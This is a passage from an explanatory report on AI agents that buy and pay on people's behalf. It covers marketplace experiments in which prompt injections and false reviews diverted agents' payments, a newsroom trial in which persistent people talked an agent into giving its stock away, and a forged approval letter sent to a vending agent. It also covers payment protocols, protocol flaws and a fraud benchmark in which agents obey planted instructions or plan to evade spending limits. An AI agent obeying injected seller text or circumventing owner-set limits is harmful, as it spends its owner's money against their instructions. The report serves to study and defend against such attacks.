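- stronger prompt injection that posed as an emergency and accused competitors of crimes or disease outbreaks.

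Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times and counted how many payments the dishonest business received, out of a possible three. They used an honest description as the comparison.

| Model behind the customers' agents | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect from any manipulation |
| GPT-4.1 | Payments mostly stayed below 1 out of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly below 1, but 1.6 with the stronger injection among restaurants |
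| GPT-4o | Injection often captured every payment; persuasion also had some effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Injection often captured every payment; false awards and reviews also worked well |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to judge |

The strongest models of the time largely resisted the injections, while the small ones did not. Size did not fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when it appeared in 2024, was vulnerable to the same injections as models small enough to run on a single computer. Newer training probably mattered too. Qwen3-14B could look safe in a chart of diverted payments, but only because its agents often failed to buy anything.

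### Taking the first offer

Even agents that resisted false claims could be poor buyers. When Bansal and colleagues varied the order in which offers arrived, every model preferred the first, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted manipulation best, chose the first offer every time in some conditions.

A seller can exploit this without making a false statement. In the example above, a suitable restaurant that charges $13 and replies first would usually beat one that charges $9 and replies second, which costs the customer an extra $4. As with the trading programs in section 5, a predictable habit is enough for an opponent to profit. A simple remedy, of the sort that helped Claudius, is software that refuses to let the agent pay until several offers have arrived or a time limit has passed.

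Models often did worse when they had more options. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do little reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. A dishonest seller with many listings might therefore do well even against a model that ignores false reviews, but the researchers did not test this.

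### People who keep trying

The Magentic experiments and the newsroom trial happened within about two months of each other, and both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was almost immune to manipulation in the simulation but ended up giving everything away in the newsroom. The comparison is imperfect because the newsroom version had fewer safeguards and days of accumulated conversation. Another important difference is that the simulated businesses used texts the researchers had written in advance and could not revise one that failed, while Long could read each refusal and try something else.

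Even attempts that never improve add up. If each attempt has a probability *q* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 140 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 94% |

A defender who sees 100 attacks from a fixed list all fail cannot rule out a 2% success rate, because at that rate all 100 would still fail about 13% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but Long's messages built on one another, and everyone in the channel could see what had worked for colleagues. A real attacker's chances would probably rise with practice. Researchers who rewrote each prompt injection attack after it failed have often broken defences that had looked strong against a fixed list.

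Bansal and colleagues note that their markets were static and that nobody learned from earlier results. They suggest that future experiments include repeated interaction and coordinated attacks. Their experiments are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating losses, as are the attacks on bank models in section 8.

The office trials have the opposite limitation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies or businesses close to the industry. Ordinary customers would try to cheat the agents less often than these customers, who knew unusually well how language models fail and risked nothing by trying. But these testers were only trying to get snacks and tungsten cubes, and those at Anthropic slowed down when the novelty wore off, whereas criminals who were making money would have had a reason to continue.

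### Trials with newer agents in 2026

By 2026 the models in these experiments had successors, and Andon Labs had moved on to larger businesses. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the vending machine at Anthropic was still running and Andon also had machines at OpenAI and xAI. Lukas Petersson, an Andon founder, said in June that he doubted people could run the vending business much better, but he has an interest in the answer and gave no financial accounts to support it.

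*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists from Fortune magazine tried to break Vendo, an Andon agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to order firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor used Claude to forge a letter from the hotel that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected that too.

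This looks better than Seymour's response to the forged minutes, but it is limited evidence of progress. Most of the reported requests were for goods that an agent might refuse to supply no matter who asked. The original Claudius also refused sensitive orders while it gave away the shop's profits. A forged letter asking for something harmless but expensive would have been a fairer comparison. Lichtenberg does not name the model or report any losses, and the test was much shorter than the one at the Wall Street Journal.

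Vendo's failures came from poor record-keeping and late ordering, not deception. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Unreliable records would also help a cheat, because an agent with such records cannot easily refute a customer who falsely claims to have paid.

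Andon's largest experiment is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the stock and hired two people, but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. The founders did not expect to make money.

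Some customers did bargain with Luna. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that one of them offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in exchange for a discount and got a free sweatshirt. A television reporter who made a similar offer for a candle got nothing. Luna gave away the sweatshirt in return for a promise, though it might have been sensible advertising. The inconsistent answers suggest that a refused customer could simply ask again another day.

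By September, Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from local news site SFGate, who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and its stock of little use to anyone. Sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. Neither account breaks down the $40,000 loss. If Luna's budget has to cover rent, five months would come to $37,500. Giveaways like the sweatshirt probably explain at most a small part of the loss.

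Newer models and better tools seem to have reduced the losses from simple persuasion and changed the kind of loss that remained. The reduction is clearest at Anthropic's own shop, where the newer Claudius usually made a profit from the same sort of customers. In 2026, the reported problems were mostly lost orders, false records and stock that nobody wanted. But nobody has repeated the newsroom trial with a 2026 agent, the same budget and the same people, and a business with few customers may see little cheating for that reason alone.

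The people who work for an agent can also take advantage of it. In August, Luna fired an employee for being late, leaving their post and charging snacks to the shop's credit card, according to the SFGate report. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted, though this reminder was accurate, unlike the one Barry gave Claudius.

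## 2025 to 2026: fraud checks when the buyer is software

AI agents have also begun to buy from ordinary shops. In agentic commerce, an agent chooses, orders or pays on somebody's behalf, and the shop and the bank have to decide whether to accept a payment from a customer who may not be present. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) describes a survey in which only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

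### The signals that disappear

According to *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article in American Banker, an AI agent provides little of the device, location and behaviour evidence used by the login checks in section 6. It runs on a cloud company's computers, so its internet address doesn't show where the customer is. It has no personal device to recognise and no typing habits, and it works so fast that a shop can mistake it for an attack. A velocity check like the one for cloned phones could flag a customer in Boston whose agent runs in a data centre in Oregon.

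Automation used to be a useful warning sign of fraud, which is why PayPal's distorted-text test worked, but it becomes less useful as honest customers start to use agents. At the British retailer John Lewis, the share of searches made by AI agents rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. The table shows what a shop learns from knowing that software placed an order, assuming that one order in 1,000 is fraudulent and that software places 60% of the fraudulent orders. Its first two rows use John Lewis's percentages, though those measure searches rather than orders.

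| Honest orders placed by software | Chance that a software order is fraudulent |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 17% |
| 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 0.3% |

In the last row, a shop that blocked all software would turn away a fifth of its honest orders.

Other agents are hard to detect because they log in to a bank account with the customer's password. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that the bank's systems cannot distinguish such an agent from the customer. The agent can do everything the customer can, and the bank has no separate record of what it did. A criminal with a stolen browser profile, like those in section 6, would look much the same to the bank.

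The bank needs to know what the customer authorised, whether a person or software is paying. At present, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

### One purchase under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply this missing information. The protocol sets rules for exchanging signed messages about a purchase. The central message is a mandate, in which the customer states what the agent may buy and under what conditions. In 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released version 0.2, which covers purchases made while the customer is away.

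The AP2 documentation gives the example of a customer who wants a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. The purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent repeats the request back to the customer. The customer approves it with a fingerprint or similar check, on a screen that the AI does not control, and signs a mandate with the conditions.
2. The agent finds a shop that offers the shoes for $95. The shop signs the order, which commits it to supplying them.
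3. The agent decides that the order meets the conditions and closes the mandate, so that it now covers this order.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks that the agent may use the customer's card and releases a payment credential with suitable limits.
5. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential is valid for this order, and the customer's bank approves or refuses the payment.

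If the request is vague, the shop can require the customer to return and confirm the order. The bank can also ask for more proof, for instance through 3-D Secure. If somebody later disputes the payment, the mandates and receipts serve as evidence.

Valid signatures show that the customer approved the conditions and that the shop offered this order, but not that the shoes are genuine, that the shop will send them or that $95 is a fair price. If another seller had them for $70, a prompt injection could have steered the agent to this more expensive shop without affecting any signature. A seller who learned the customer's limit could charge $99. A customer deceived by a scammer, like the teacher in section 7, can sign a mandate as sincerely as she can approve a bank transfer.

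Mastercard describes the same gap, writing that a payment may be technically authorised without reflecting what the user intended. AP2 does not specify who pays when that happens. Its stated aim is to give the payment networks evidence to use in applying their own rules.

### Competing schemes

Several other companies have published schemes, which do different jobs.

| Scheme | Backers | What it provides | Status |
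|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google, now the FIDO Alliance | A signed record of what the customer approved | Version 0.2, early pilots |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google | Evidence of the customer's authorisation | With the FIDO Alliance since 2026 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Proof of which agent sent a request | Launched October 2025 |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | A link from a chatbot to a shop's checkout | Announced September 2025 |
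| x402 | Coinbase | Payment for an online service before delivery | In use for very small payments |
| Machine Payments Protocol | Stripe and Tempo | Single payments and pay-as-you-go sessions | In use |

The descriptions of the Visa and OpenAI schemes come from an unofficial guide, Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*. Visa's scheme helps a shop distinguish a known agent from an impostor but, unlike AP2, does not carry the customer's instructions. With x402, a server replies to a request with a price, and the agent pays before it receives anything. The payment is irreversible, with no equivalent of a chargeback.

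In July 2026 Lumar's *AP2* described adoption of Google's protocol as "early pilots". The card networks have gone somewhat further. The bank Santander has completed live agent payments with Mastercard in Europe and with Visa in Latin America, according to Trusted Agents' *The Grammar of Agentic Commerce*. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, another unofficial source, reported in June that Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT.

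### Flaws that a better model cannot fix

Section 9 described agents that people talked into bad deals, and newer models resisted this better. Some failures have nothing to do with the model. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, examined three systems that let agents find services and pay for them, and counted 33 flaws that an attacker could exploit whichever model the agent used. They fall into five groups:

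- the system accepts descriptions from a marketplace without checking that they are authentic;
- it takes the account to be paid from a source that an attacker can control;
- it exposes passwords or similar secrets in places such as logs;
- it checks a payment and carries it out in separate steps;
- it checks who is making a request, but not whether they have permission to make it.

An agent can overspend when requests arrive together if the system checks the budget and deducts the payment in separate steps. Suppose the agent has $100 left and two orders for $80 arrive at the same moment. If the system checks both before it deducts either, both pass. In Louck's experiment, two copies of a payment program spent the same money twice in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the delay between the steps.

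The largest group, with 13 flaws, was missing permission checks, which resemble the comparison that many banks left out of chip and PIN. Fourteen of the 33 flaws were in AP2's reference code, a sample that developers use as a starting point, and Louck demonstrated only one of those 14 in a complete working run. They are not evidence that anyone has stolen money through AP2. Louck also built a separate program that blocked four of the five groups for traffic passing through it. He designed both the attacks and the defence, so an outsider might find a way round it.

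Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 142 papers, protocol documents and reports, and traced 12 routes by which a failure in one part of such a system causes harm in another. For example, a planted instruction may corrupt the agent's reasoning and then lead to an irreversible payment. They concluded that no single layer can secure the whole system. They acknowledge that some of the routes are speculative because few documented cases support them.

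### Twenty kinds of fraud

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested how well a fraud detection system can protect an agent that spends money. Srivastava and Paul both work for Gordon AI, a company in this business. They simulated sessions, each a series of actions by one agent, using prices from 1,647 real service operations and data from 1,068 real payments. Only six agents made those payments, and one made 81.6% of them, so they based the simulated prices on the wider catalogue of operations.

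They distinguish five levels at which somebody could notice a fraud.

| Level | What is visible there |
|---|---|
| Agent | Its reasoning and the text it has read |
| Payment request | The amount, the payee and the service |
| Payment network | Whether the payment went through |
| Seller | Its usual prices, age and reputation |
| Owner | What the owner authorised, and spending by the owner's other agents |

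No single company sees all five levels. The tested system used mainly the first two, and Srivastava and Paul did not count a missing alert as a failure when the evidence was at a level the detector had no data from.

They set the thresholds using honest sessions alone, so they could not tune the system to the attacks in the test. They aimed to send at most 10% of honest sessions for review and to block 1%. On 1,821 new honest sessions, the system flagged 6.5% and blocked 0.9%. Two repetitions with fresh simulated agents gave false positive rates of 7.6% and 7.2%.

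| Type of fraud | Share of sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Breaking a rule | Wrong identity 100%; repeated payment request 96%; payment over the limit 90%; too many payments 11%; substituted payee 6%; purchase outside the agent's field 3% |
| Staying within each rule | Gradually rising payments 89%; split payments 53%; disguised services 6%; rotating payees 0% |
| Genuine seller takes too much | Charging for retries 100%; fees added in stages 43%; price discrimination 6%; inferior service 4%; overcharging 3%; invented fee 0% |
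| Agent misled or misbehaving | Planning to evade a limit 72%; action that contradicts its stated reason 59%; obeying a planted instruction 38%; misleading tool description 35% |

The system flagged eight of the 20 frauds no more often than it flagged honest sessions, so its alerts for those eight were no better than chance. The result for too many payments is hardly better, because 11% is only four of 37 sessions. The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because checking an identity was a simple comparison and the system caught charges for retries only because it flags any double payment, malicious or not.

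That second check may be the most useful part of the system. In the simulation, a fifth of payments fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries result in a double payment, so there are about nine double payments per 100. The system flagged 410 of the 411 sessions with accidental double payments.

Srivastava and Paul also tried garak, a widely used program that scans for attempts to manipulate language models. It detected a standard manipulation they supplied as a control, but none of the four frauds involving the agent. It did not flag an agent's plan to split a payment to stay below a limit, because nobody had manipulated the agent in a way it was built to detect.

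### How an overcharge hides

In six of the 20 frauds, the seller has the right name and the right account, and in most cases provides the service, so an identity check correctly finds nothing wrong. The buyer's only evidence of an overcharge is the price, but honest sellers sometimes charge more than they quoted too. In the simulation, the dishonest sellers charged between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quoted price, while 14.6% of honest purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quote and 4.8% cost more than 1.45 times.

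The price limit that fitted the review budget was 1.45 times the quote, so an agent quoted $1.00 would accept a charge of $1.30 from a dishonest seller. Suppose one purchase in 100 is an overcharge and the owner lowers the limit to 1.15 times the quote to catch them all. Out of 1,000 purchases, the system would flag ten overcharges and about 145 honest price rises.

This limit does not fully explain the poor result. If the overcharges were spread evenly between 1.15 and 1.70, nearly half would have exceeded 1.45 times the quote, yet the system flagged only 3% of these sessions. It bases its decision on a combined score, and a high price may not have raised that score enough.

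Information from outside the purchase would help more than a new threshold. A seller can raise its price slowly until an agent treats the higher price as normal, but if the price is also checked against the advertised one, the seller would have to raise it for everyone to avoid detection. Protocols with a proper checkout can also tie the quote to the order, which makes a later difference between them easy to spot. Srivastava and Paul had no agent payments of that kind to test.

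### When a review costs more than the payment

The median payment in Gordon AI's data was $0.007. At an assumed $1 each, a human review costs 143 times as much as that payment. PayPal's analysts examined payments large enough to justify their time, but here the owner would save money by never reviewing payments. Srivastava and Paul compare the total cost of their system, including the fraud it misses, with the value of the payments it protects.

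| Median payment | Cost as a multiple of payment value |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5.00 | 0.22 |

They put the break-even point near five cents and conclude that the problem disappears for agents that spend dollars. This is too optimistic for most businesses, because more than a fifth of the test sessions contained an attack. Reviews pay for themselves only if

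*b* × *r* × *v* > *F* × *R*,

where *b* and *r* are the base rate and the share of frauds caught, as in section 1, *v* is the loss a review prevents, *F* the share of all sessions flagged and *R* the cost of a review. The system caught 44% of attacks overall. If 1% of sessions were fraudulent, it would flag about 6.9% of all sessions, and each fraud would have to cost about $16 before $1 reviews were worthwhile.

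For tiny payments, Srivastava and Paul suggest reviewing an agent once enough evidence about it has accumulated, rather than reviewing individual payments. An owner who does this accepts some losses before the review. A 30% overcharge on a $0.007 payment is about a fifth of a cent, but a million such overcharges add up to $2,100.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Most proposals restrict the agent or make losses easier to recover, because detection is weak and review is expensive. The last column of the table is a prediction based on how fraudsters responded to similar controls described in earlier sections.

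| Defence | What it limits | Cost in autonomy | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Large losses | The agent cannot make unusual purchases | Take many small sums |
| Approved payees | Payments to strangers | The agent cannot try a new shop | Win approval, then overcharge |
| Delay before payment | Rushed mistakes | The agent misses short-lived offers | Offer goods that are hard to reclaim later |
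| Revocable mandate | Losses after discovery | The owner has to watch the agent | Take the money quickly |
| Records | False claims in disputes | Little, but less privacy | Commit frauds that leave valid records |
| Liability rules | Fraud the liable company can prevent | Companies may refuse agents | Move to payments outside the rule |

Spending caps work best when they limit the total spent over a period as well as the size of each payment. With a cap of $50 a day and a weekly check, the owner can lose at most $350 before noticing. A cap of $50 on each payment alone doesn't limit the total loss. The system also has to count simultaneous payments together, or an attacker could use the flaw that Louck measured to exceed the cap.

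A list of approved payees should stop an attacker from redirecting a payment to a new account, and it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. None of the three systems that Louck studied had such a list by default. Such a list would not stop fraud by a genuine seller on it, so it would not prevent any of those six frauds. It also removes much of the benefit of having an agent search for better prices.

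Delaying payments conflicts with some of the purchases agents are meant to make. Google's example for version 0.2 of AP2 is buying tickets the moment they go on sale. A bank could hold a $5,000 payment for a day and let the ticket purchase through, but x402 leaves no time for a delay because the seller provides nothing until the agent has paid.

A customer can revoke an agent's permission only if someone else can actually cut off its access. An agent that has the customer's password can keep logging in until the bank changes the login details, even if the customer has told the bank to stop it. National Law Review recommends that banks prepare to change those details, and suggests official connections with separate permissions and limits for each agent.

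On 22 September 2026, six banks (Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) warned that agentic commerce could increase fraud, scams and disputes. They worried that agents might type card details straight into websites or steer customers to payment methods with weaker protection. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports that the banks want better records of the customer's instructions, identity and intent. Their principles for agentic commerce are voluntary and have no timetable, though The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that a paper on how to apply them will follow.

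Records are more useful for deciding who should pay after a fraud than for detecting it. They would not have exposed the payment hijack that Louck describes, in which the signatures were valid and the log looked normal.

### Who bears the loss

The six banks want liability to reflect where the risk or error entered the transaction. That would give the company best able to prevent a fraud a reason to do so, much as Britain's refund rule did with receiving banks. But this principle is hard to apply when a customer gave vague instructions, the agent misread them and the seller took advantage.

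Large American banks have kept agents out or put the risk on their customers. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they block outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Wells Fargo still allows them, but its terms from 24 November treat every payment an agent starts as authorised by the customer. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens have also made customers responsible for outside agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents until it has settled who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

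Michelle (2026) notes in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that these terms do not override federal consumer law, so they may not always hold. The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move idle savings to an account that pays more. A customer with $10,000 earns about $10 a year at 0.1%, the average rate for checking accounts, and $330 at 3.3%. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

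It is less clear who bears the loss on card purchases. IXOPAY, a payments company, claims in *What the payments industry is telling us about trust in agentic commerce* that shops bear the risk by default, but it sells a product meant to solve this problem. Shops told the six banks that they feared more chargebacks for reasons outside their control. Visa and others were still working on liability standards in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use Trust and Identity to Build Agentic Commerce*. With x402, the agent's owner bears the loss unless the seller chooses to return the money.

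The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls liability unresolved in Britain too, and expects a Financial Conduct Authority review to address it. GLEIF (2026), a foundation that promotes digital identity for organisations, argues that existing law can assign responsibility but that proof of what the customer delegated is missing.

That proof would also protect shops and banks from dishonest customers. Where payments can be reversed, Srivastava and Paul expect the most common fraud to be customers falsely claiming that the agent acted without permission. A signed mandate would disprove a customer's claim that they never asked for the shoes, but it would help less against a claim that the agent chose the wrong pair.
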